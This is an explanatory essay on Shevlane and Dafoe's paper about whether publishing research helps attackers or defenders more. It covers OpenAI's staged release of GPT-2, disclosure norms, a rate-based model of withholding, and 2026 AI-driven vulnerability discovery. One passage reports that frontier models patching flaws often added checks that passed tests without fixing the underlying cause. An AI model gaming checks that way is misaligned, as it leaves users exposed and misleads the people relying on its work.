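# Shevlane and Dafoe's "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge"

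## What dispute prompted the paper, and what question does it ask?

Publishing research that could be misused may help both attackers and the people who defend against them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which effect is larger for research on artificial intelligence (AI). They tentatively conclude that publication does more to promote misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security. AI researchers had borrowed heavily from computer security when they argued about openness.

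Toby Shevlane, of the University of Oxford's law faculty, and Allan Dafoe, of its department of politics and international relations, both belonged to the university's Centre for the Governance of AI. Their short paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society that two professional bodies, the AAAI and the ACM, held in New York on 7 and 8 February 2020. The dispute that prompted the paper had begun almost exactly a year earlier.

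### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, the AI developer OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it writes. Alongside the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but it withheld the full version's trained parameters, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

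OpenAI wrote that it was not sure the decision was right and that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to talk. In May it named its approach staged release. It would publish successively larger versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next, while selected partners examined the largest ones. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI had thanked Dafoe for comments on a draft of the February post.

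"Responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security. If a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program and tells everyone at once, intruders can exploit it while every user is still exposed, but if she tells nobody, the next person to find it may be less scrupulous. So she warns the program's maker privately, they agree on a date to make the flaw public, and the maker prepares a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw) before then. If the maker ignores her warning, she may publish anyway once the time she first proposed has run out, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains.

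CERT/CC, an American center that handles reports of such flaws, prefers to call the same practice coordinated disclosure. It explains in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that the two sides disagree about what "responsible" means. Makers call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, and finders call it irresponsible to be slow with one. Security specialists still disagree about when to publish, in how much detail and to whom. There is less disagreement about the purpose, which CERT/CC describes as reducing the adversary's advantage during the repair.

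OpenAI stretched the term "responsible disclosure" by applying it to GPT-2. Delaying publication of a software flaw gives the software's maker time to fix it, but no one could fix the risks of GPT-2 in the same way. OpenAI's partners could study the model and work on detecting its output, but much of the adjustment would fall to ordinary readers, who, OpenAI wrote, would "need to become more skeptical of text they find online".

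### The replies

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed three arguments in the reaction to GPT-2 that were familiar from decades of debate about software flaws in computer security. The first is that attackers will find a flaw anyway, since anyone can search a program for it. The second is that knowing the attack helps defense, since nobody can patch a flaw they have not heard of. The third is that secrecy does not protect software, a view usually expressed with the slogan that there is no "security through obscurity".

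Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, used all three. In mid-2019 his team released Grover, a model it had designed to write fake news, because it believed defenders need to see what a malicious author could do. Zellers defended the release in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient. He wrote that the largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary would build its own model, probably a bigger one. He took the term "threat modeling", the study of the attacks an adversary might use, from computer security, and presented Grover as both the best threat model available and a good detector of machine-written news. He added that withholding such prototypes might make the threat worse.

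One of his premises, which did not come from computer security, was that Grover and GPT-2 were still too weak and too hard to steer to do significant damage. This premise concerned the models of one particular year, and Shevlane and Dafoe answered that the weakness was already disappearing, since Grover itself and a later model could use an article's title to guide what they wrote.

Zellers was also more cautious than the slogans suggest, and in practice he and OpenAI did not differ very much. Anyone could download the smaller Grovers, but his team vetted each applicant for the largest one and had shared it with more than 30 research teams by the time he wrote. The team made that version public only some months later. He disliked the vetting, which was slow and devised by his group alone, and he wanted the field to agree on norms that discourage releasing attacks without defenses.

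According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's delay on the ground that such models were not dangerous. In September 2019 Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters that let users set the style and subject of the text with short codes. It was the largest language model publicly released up to that point. Socher now acknowledged the dangers but saw them as a reason for openness. Salesforce wrote in its announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*: "Similar to information security research, it is necessary for these tools to be accessible". The comparison with information security holds only if someone can use that access to build a working defense. The closest thing to a patch that Salesforce offered was the hope that CTRL would advance research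 on detecting machine-written text.

Salesforce took precautions, but none of them restricted who could have the model. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe a pre-release review by experts at the Partnership on AI, which was working on publication norms, and an exercise in which the team imagined malicious uses. They also added a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about what they were doing with the model.

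Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, reasoned that OpenAI's strategy of withholding the full GPT-2 model depended on the model being hard to copy, so they tried to copy it. In *OpenGPT-2*, published in August 2019, they and their colleagues reported that the two students, who had no earlier experience with language models, had trained a model of the same size that predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, and they published the result. They argued that an overwhelming number of other people could do the same, and that withholding large models achieved nothing useful because those models were also the best available tool against machine-written text.

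The experiment is good evidence that others can replicate a model while its release is delayed, but weaker evidence about what attackers could do alone. The students started from Grover's published code, found many of its settings reusable, and ran the training on computers that Google supplied. Their low cost was partly due to what other researchers had already made public. OpenAI said that same month that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. But these groups were willing to discuss their work with OpenAI, so we cannot infer from their number how many propagandists or fraudsters could have done the same.

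In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan also compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. The comparison works only if a defense against machine-written propaganda takes about as long to prepare as a patch.

OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's article *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to an appeal to publish GPT-2 in full. Its author rejected the comforting comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

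### How the episode ended

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, nearly nine months after first announcing it (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). OpenAI reported that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. In a Cornell University survey, people rated them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Outside such tests, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated actors could replicate a language model without its help. Other developers had released larger models since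 August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. In OpenAI's longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) defended staged release as a way to allow time for analyzing risks and benefits as the models grew, and recommended closer coordination between AI developers.

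This outcome settled very little. The apparent absence of misuse could mean that GPT-2 was never dangerous, as some critics had said, that it was too incoherent to be worth misusing, or that the misuse escaped notice. We also can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. Shevlane and Dafoe did not rest their case on the result. They last consulted their online sources on 3 November, two days before the full release, and they objected to the reasoning, which took a refrain about software flaws and applied it to AI research without showing that it holds there, though it may.

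### What the paper builds on, and what it leaves out

They turned to older work outside AI for a way to show it. Scholars of international relations study how inventions such as the machine gun shift the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. The legal scholar Peter Swire had asked a question closer to theirs. He began with two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere, the security engineer's "no security through obscurity" and the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In his standard case, open-source software, anyone can read the code, which helps attackers a little and defenders a lot. Disclosing military secrets has the reverse effect.

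Swire attributes much of the difference to repetition. A hidden defense works best against a first attack, and an enemy attacking a military base may get only one chance. Hackers can probe a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly, with little effort, until they learn how its hidden defenses work. An army also knows who its own people are and can order them to act, whereas a software maker has countless users and cannot inform them without attackers learning the same information.

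The political scientists Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel examined the American government's turn toward secrecy after the attacks of September 2001. Their paper *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010) asks when a government should release information that terrorists could use, and finds that release is often the better choice when society at large can make more use of the information than terrorists can. In one of their examples, two researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to show that a known terrorist could get past checks at the US border by degrading his own prints. The researchers used the same data to find a remedy. Taking prints from more fingers when a person's prints were poor improved the system, even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked. In another example, official reports on weak defenses at commercial nuclear plants helped overcome the industry's resistance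 to paying for stricter standards. Shevlane and Dafoe took two factors from this work: how likely it is that attackers already have the knowledge, and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

Shevlane and Dafoe extend the idea of an offense-defense balance to individual pieces of knowledge. The balance of a piece of knowledge is how much it benefits attackers compared with defenders in existing circumstances. This can differ from the balance of the technology itself. Nuclear weapons overwhelmingly favor the attacker, but knowing about the danger of fallout helps people protect themselves. Their framework lists factors on each side of the comparison, and one can apply it to a whole field, a subfield or a single publication.

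Shevlane and Dafoe ask about the security value of disclosure, which they define as the harm from misuse that a disclosure prevents minus the harm from misuse that it makes possible. Disclosure ranges from a private warning to full publication with code and trained models. Misuse means direct and deliberate harm. They set aside careless use and unsafe defects, although they suggest in an appendix that much of their analysis would also apply there, except that researchers can then repair the technology itself, before publication if necessary. They also exclude wider upheavals that might follow as a technology spreads, such as unemployment or military instability.

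The other, larger omission is the broader benefits of open science, which contributes to economic growth and further research, lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, and connects scientists across borders. Because the framework doesn't count these benefits, a publication could have a negative security value and still be worth making. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore call their framework one input to an assessment of publication norms and say it should not be the basis for one.

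## What decides whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe list more factors for defenders than for attackers. An attacker needs only a working method, but a defender must find a remedy and then get it to everyone exposed.

### The factors on each side

Attackers might have obtained the knowledge even if nobody had published it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. They might discover it independently, as when a burglar works out how to open a common lock, or get it from other attackers, as when one gang sells another a way into a bank's network. The more likely this is, the less a publication helps attackers.

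Publication also does nothing for an attacker who can't find, understand or use it. This is absorption and application capacity, and it has three parts:

- Receptiveness is whether attackers notice the work and can follow it. A fraudster who never reads machine-learning papers learns nothing from one.
- Sufficiency is whether the publication gives them enough to act on. A correct design for a nuclear weapon is not enough for someone with no uranium.
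- Transferability is how well the knowledge passes from the laboratory to a stranger. A program copies perfectly, but a biologist's knack for growing a difficult virus does not fit into a methods section.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) restate this factor as how much a publication discloses, how it presents the material and how attentive its readers are.

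The same two factors apply to defenders. A software company that has already found a flaw gains nothing when an outsider announces it, and a small hospital with no security staff may never read the announcement. Three more factors apply to defenders alone:

- Resources for finding solutions are the people and money that turn to the problem once it is known. News of a flaw in a popular open-source program can set hundreds of volunteers to work.
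- Availability of effective solutions is whether there is a good remedy to find. Programmers can usually correct a coding error, but no one has a comparable correction for a convincing lie.
- Difficulty of propagation is what it costs to get the remedy adopted everywhere. A phone maker can send out an update overnight, while a city that learns its door locks are weak has to replace them door by door.

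Defenders need all of these last three factors, so their effects are closer to multiplying than adding. Even a thousand researchers can't help if no remedy exists, and a remedy doesn't help if nobody installs it.

### "Someone else will publish it soon"

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave one common argument off the list. Researchers who want to publish often argue that another group will publish the same result within months, so their own decision changes little. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes this reasoning at a March 2019 dinner where the Partnership on AI and OpenAI had guests play the review panel of an imaginary company. The reasoning there was that similar work might appear a few months or years later even if one laboratory declined to publish, so it seemed more realistic to ask what a delay could accomplish.

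Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Suppose ten laboratories are about to reach the same dangerous result. Each can truthfully say that its own paper adds nothing because nine others are coming. If all ten publish, attackers get the result, yet no laboratory thinks it made a difference. The framework is meant to assess the combined effect of all ten publishing.

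The exclusion covers only publication by other researchers, so what attackers would discover for themselves still counts. This distinguishes some replies to GPT-2 that sounded alike. Zellers wrote that a serious adversary would build its own model, which is a claim about counterfactual possession and belongs in the framework. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that an overwhelming number of people could copy GPT-2. Their argument belongs in the framework only insofar as those people are attackers, rather than researchers who would publish their copies.

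The case for a common rule is partly statistical. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning people who can each take a step, such as publishing, and who judge its value with some random error. The most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If the step is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about one half. The prediction that someone will publish anyway may then be correct, but only because someone is likely to make a mistake that a common rule could prevent.

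*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises a similar concern that if AI companies take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The biosecurity essay *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* extends the concern to repeating dangerous details that are already public. Each repetition seems nearly harmless, but together they make the details easy for anyone to find.

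By contrast, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, judge information by the capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies a similar test to AI models. This approach is easier to defend when the knowledge is already public than when a rival might publish it.

Many AI companies consider their competitors when deciding how strictly to protect their own models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found this in at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks. They warn that a company may misjudge a rival's model or safeguards, and that small increases in risk can accumulate. In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk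 system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, another leading AI developer, changed its policy in February 2026, arguing mainly that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

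That separation is sensible, because choosing a rule for a field is a different problem from choosing what to do without one. Shevlane and Dafoe's exclusion suits the first problem. A laboratory that has to decide before a rule exists would overestimate its own influence if it ignored what its rivals were about to release.

### The Goldilocks zone

A publication can be useless to some attackers and very valuable to others. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe describe a Goldilocks zone of people who gain most because they can use the published knowledge but could not discover it themselves. The zone excludes an "Einstein", who would have made the discovery anyway, and a "script kiddie" (hackers' slang for an amateur who runs other people's attack programs without understanding them), who could not use a new theoretical insight.

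Lewis and colleagues had made a similar distinction for biology. They argued that scientists can share easily discovered hazards if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, because those attackers probably know about them already. But publicizing the same hazards can be risky if the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, because many would never have discovered the hazards on their own.

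Whom a publication helps depends on what the researchers release. An insight helps a skilled team that has the computers to build on it. Code also helps people who can run and adjust a training program but could not have written one. Trained weights, the parameters of a finished model, help anyone who can run the model, possibly including an unskilled "script kiddie". They can also help an "Einstein" who knows how to build a model but can't afford to train it.

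Some models are hard to use even after their weights are published. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommended running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips used for AI. An amateur who downloads such a model may not have the hardware to run it.

### GPT-2, factor by factor

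GPT-2 shows how the factors work together. In February 2019, OpenAI chose a middle option between publishing only the technical paper and publishing it with the training code and the full model's weights. According to *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), AI researchers often published papers without the models, data and code that others would need to replicate the work easily.

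| Factor | Paper alone | Paper, code and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers: independent discovery | A state agency could probably reach the idea; a lone spammer could not | The agency could train its own model at some cost; the spammer could not |
| Attackers: sharing | The idea spreads easily but helps only those who can train a model | One attacker with a trained model could copy it for others |
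| Attackers: receptiveness | Mostly specialists read it | Amateurs can try the model without reading the paper |
| Attackers: sufficiency | They still need data, code and computing power | They can generate text at once |
| Attackers: transferability | Unwritten know-how gets lost | The files copy perfectly |
| Defenders: counterfactual possession | Large platforms could develop the method themselves | Large platforms could train a model; many university groups could not |
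| Defenders: absorption and application | They learn the method but have no model to study | They can produce unlimited samples and test detectors on them |
| Defenders: resources | Groups able to train a large model can work on detection | Many more groups can |
| Defenders: effective solutions | Imperfect detection and warier readers | Much the same |
| Defenders: propagation | Platforms can install a detector; readers change their habits slowly | The same |

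The full release of GPT-2 would have saved attackers most of the work. A state agency could easily have paid to replicate the model, as Gokaslan and Cohen did. The weights made the difference for small operators, who might have wanted a text generator but would never have trained one.

Defenders would have gained too, since more groups could have worked on detection. But more access does not guarantee a better remedy or make readers adapt faster. Unless the extra researchers found something new, the factors in the last two rows would have limited defenders' gains. OpenAI could also get part of the defensive benefit by giving the large model to selected partners, with less risk of arming small operators.

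Receptiveness is harder to control than the table suggests. Lewis and colleagues point out that a public dispute over whether to release hazardous information also draws attention to it. Some people who would never have read the GPT-2 paper probably learned about machine-written propaganda because OpenAI decided to withhold the model.

### Agreeing on the factors but not on the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe leave measuring and weighing their factors to later research, so the table doesn't show whether OpenAI should have released the full model.

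Two assessors could fill in every row identically and still disagree about which side benefits more. One believes that amateurs with GPT-2 would mostly produce spam that existing filters catch, so she gives more weight to the gain for detection research. The other believes that the same amateurs could swamp small forums that have no filters, so he gives more weight to the help for attackers. They disagree about how many such amateurs there are and how much damage each would do, and no row contains either number. More discussion may not resolve this, since Bostrom and colleagues observe that people often still disagree about a project's net value after being thoroughly briefed and deliberating together. Seger and colleagues say that Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion about AI is tentative because so many factors influence the balance that outcomes are hard to predict reliably.

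Assessors could at least check that they have the same attacker in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that AI developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. He proposes describing each attacker before testing a model, using defined levels of technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and available time. This would make attackers' absorption and application capacity much less vague. It does not cover defenders or show how many attackers of each kind exist.

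A commenter on a 2020 forum post, *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, wondered whether publishing frameworks for risk analysis might backfire, because people would tick boxes and shift responsibility instead of thinking afresh about a new threat. Someone replied that Shevlane and Dafoe's framework organizes considerations and is too abstract to use as a checklist, so it would more likely prompt thought than replace it. Even box-ticking could be an improvement where people would otherwise hardly think about the risks.

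The reply is reasonable, but the framework's looseness also creates a problem. The factors have no set weights, so a laboratory can consider all of them honestly and still reach the decision it favored from the start.

### Turning two factors into rates

Commey builds a mathematical model that expresses two of the factors as numbers, counterfactual possession and how quickly defenders can put protection in place.

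Suppose a developer withholds a model. A given group may still obtain an adequate substitute by building one, stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary or using a competitor's release. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which this happens, per year. Commey assumes that the rate is constant, so the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Let q be the useful capability the model gives the group once they have it. Releasing the model gives it to them immediately, but by year t this makes a difference only if they would otherwise still be waiting. The expected capability that release adds at that date is therefore

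q × e^(−λt).

In one of Commey's examples, q is 1 for both groups and t is one year. Adversaries acquire substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year, so they wait five years on average. Defenders acquire them at a rate of 1.5 per year, so they wait about eight months. Release then adds 0.82 for the adversaries and 0.22 for the defenders, because the defenders would probably have had a substitute by then anyway.

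Commey is mainly concerned with the opposite case, in which well-funded adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, so withholding a model hinders defenders more. His baseline rates for finding substitutes are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. With q at 1 for both, release would add 0.39 to the adversaries after a year and 0.50 to the defenders. A difference in usefulness can also reverse this ordering. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, release adds 0.68 to them and 0.61 to the defenders.

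Commey calls amateurs opportunistic attackers and supposes that they have almost no way to get a substitute for what is released, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly all of q. Script kiddies fit this description when someone gives them a finished model they can run.

Commey's λ includes competitors' releases, which Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out. The rates for separate routes add up, so a reader who agrees with them can subtract that one. Suppose competitors' releases account for 0.55 of the adversaries' 0.95. Without them the rate is 0.40, and release adds 0.67 for adversaries instead of 0.39. But the defenders' rate would also fall, so release would add more for them too. Leaving out competitors' releases therefore makes a publication look more consequential on both sides, which does not automatically favor withholding.

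The second calculation concerns a head start. A developer gives the model to selected defenders first and releases it publicly τ (tau) years later. The defenders finish deploying protection at a rate μ (mu), and sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate λ_S. The head start succeeds if the protection is in place before the adversaries have a substitute and before the public release. The probability is

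μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the public release.

With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ_S = 4), a one-year head start (τ = 1) succeeds with a probability of about 0.11. A longer one hardly helps, since even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine. With Commey's baseline values of μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds with a probability of about 0.70. The nine months that OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full are therefore a poor measure of how much protection the delay gave. That protection depended on what defenders deployed in that time and how soon adversaries could build something similar.

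All of these parameter values are illustrative, and the preferred policy changes with them. Commey then compares four policies, counting the wider benefits of openness that Shevlane and Dafoe set aside. Across 2,048 combinations of values, releasing open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent, giving defenders a head start in 31.3 percent, keeping access under the developer's control in 18.3 percent, and releasing weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the values, so they are not probabilities. Developer-controlled access came out best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones.

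Commey lists six quantities that the model needs but nobody has measured. One is how long real adversaries and defenders take to obtain a substitute. Another is how many attackers could act only because of an easy public release, and how much harm they would do. The two assessors of GPT-2 would need the figures on these attackers to settle their disagreement.

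## Why would disclosure help in software but not in biology?

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that computer security has good reasons to publish. Their explanation rests on four premises about software flaws:

1. A patch is quick to make, often taking a few weeks.
2. The patch removes the flaw completely.
3. The patch spreads easily. Many programs update themselves over the internet, and a website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once.
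4. Attackers would probably find the flaw anyway, because software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

Together, these premises make a reasonable case for publishing a software flaw, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. The paper then discusses fields where one or more of the premises fail.

### Pathogens, drones, locks and centrifuges

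One factor is the availability of effective solutions. If a laboratory publishes a method for making a new virus, the warning helps defenders only if they can act on it, and against some viruses they can do little. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote.

Shevlane and Dafoe concede that publication could be better if researchers can develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time. They don't say how long that is, and the time needed varies widely between diseases. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but the drug combinations that control HIV arrived only in the mid-1990s. For COVID-19, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. Publishing that genome was clearly right, since the virus was already spreading and vaccine designers needed the sequence. But if a publication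 had enabled an attack, even eleven months would be a long time to wait for a defense.

Two more premises of the case for software disclosure are weak in biology. A software patch can install automatically, but factories must make every dose of a vaccine and health workers must give it to people who may not want it. Attackers are also less likely to make a scientific discovery on their own than to find a software flaw, so publishing the discovery helps them more than publishing the flaw would.

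Limits on attackers' capacity to absorb and apply knowledge, however, make disclosure in biology less dangerous, since a published method for making a virus is useless without a laboratory, materials and practical skill. The paper's comparison of fields omits this factor and focuses on whether a cheap, effective defense exists. The biology example therefore shows that defenders may gain very little from a publication, but not how much attackers gain.

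Drones present a similar problem for airports and oil facilities. A drone can strike many points on a large site and approach each along many paths, so guards can't simply block its route. The missing factor is again an effective solution, since in 2020 there was no effective defense that most sites could afford.

Locks are a different case because a remedy existed but was hard to deploy widely. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. That would mean losing a useful feature and changing the locks by hand in every building. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a clash of cultures, since Blaze had applied the habits of computer security, where flaws are easier to patch,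 to physical locks.

Their last example is research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing it would have helped countries such as India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, and neither could have defended itself adequately against a nuclear bomb. The few protections that exist, such as shelters, don't depend on knowing how to build a centrifuge. So two factors weigh against publication, the lack of a solution and the poor transferability of offensive knowledge into defensive knowledge. They note one complication: a country that acquires the bomb can deter attackers by threatening to retaliate. The framework has no obvious place for this, since the same knowledge then protects a country by increasing its ability to attack.

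### Do the software premises still hold?

The paper treats software as the favorable case. In 2026 a flood of AI-discovered flaws put that to the test.

Anthropic built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was very good at finding software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organizations responsible for important software and withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month.

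Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where fixes usually depend on volunteer maintainers. It estimated that maintainers had received reports of 530 serious flaws and patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which fits the first premise. But that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest. Backlogs can also lengthen the wait, since a small project that fixed one serious flaw at a time at that pace would need almost a year to fix 25. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches.

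Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that its policy allows before publication, so more patches would follow. It had probably not counted some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. The reports were also adding work for people who already had too much to do.

Companies that repaired their own code moved much faster. They did not have to persuade an outside volunteer that a flaw was real and then wait for a repair. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, though Anthropic did not give their severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

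The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost nothing had been patched, called the data "fishy", and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Coordinated disclosure explains some of the secrecy, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check later that the published details match. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, provides some support for Schneier's suspicion. Among flaws that both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as serious, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent.

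By November there was enough data to check Anthropic's first reason. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the latest count of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. He counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 that maintainers had received but not marked as fixed. These figures cover all severities, so they aren't comparable to the 530 and 75 from May. The right baseline is the dashboard figure that *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) passed on to a security mailing list in May, which also covers all severities and shows 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched.

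Anthropic's November total of 629 patches, published on its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), is much higher than Garrity's. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) attributes the gap to definitions. Anthropic counts every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered its report, while Garrity counts ledger entries with the status "fixed". Neither figure includes fixes that partners made to their own products.

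| Open-source flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious only, 22 May 2026 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All severities, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| All severities, 2 November 2026, every released fix | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| All severities, 2 November 2026, ledger status "fixed" | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The choice of definition also changes the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November, compared with nearly 12,000 new findings. Anthropic's count of released fixes rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, so repair continued but fell far behind discovery.

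Even the more generous count does not support the hope that patches would mostly arrive within 90 days. By November, the 1,596 flaws reported by May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for these flaws, over 900 would still have been open, apart from any that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates and any that maintainers had decided not to fix.

Some reports also described flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analyzed 34 of them, finding that 19 were not security flaws and confirming six as minor. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, because so many were arriving. Handling reports privately takes time that curl's maintainers no longer have, and they evidently think secrecy isn't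 worth it for lesser flaws.

### Incomplete patches and slow users

The second premise, that a patch removes the flaw completely, depends on who writes the patch. AI could ease the shortage of maintainers by writing patches as well as finding flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models in 2026 on six complex, high-impact flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's behavior otherwise unchanged. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The sample was small and the flaws were difficult, so the models may do better on easier ones, but for now skilled engineers still have to check their patches.

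The weak point of the third premise is the user. Murphy and Stone (2025) study organizations that rely on old software and are slow to install fixes in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The same year, the credit agency Equifax installed a patch for a serious flaw within days but missed one old web application. Intruders got in through that application and took records on about 148 million Americans.

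Some users can't install a fix even if they want to. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, web server operators could update quickly, but owners of industrial controllers and other devices containing the same code had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to prepare its own update. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the owners never received one.

Murphy and Stone argue that AI makes such delays more dangerous. Anyone who studies a patch can learn what was wrong, and AI can help turn that information into a working attack. One of them used a publicly available model to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from published descriptions of the flaws and the history of the code. Disclosing a flaw with a patch therefore protects people who update promptly but can expose those who don't.

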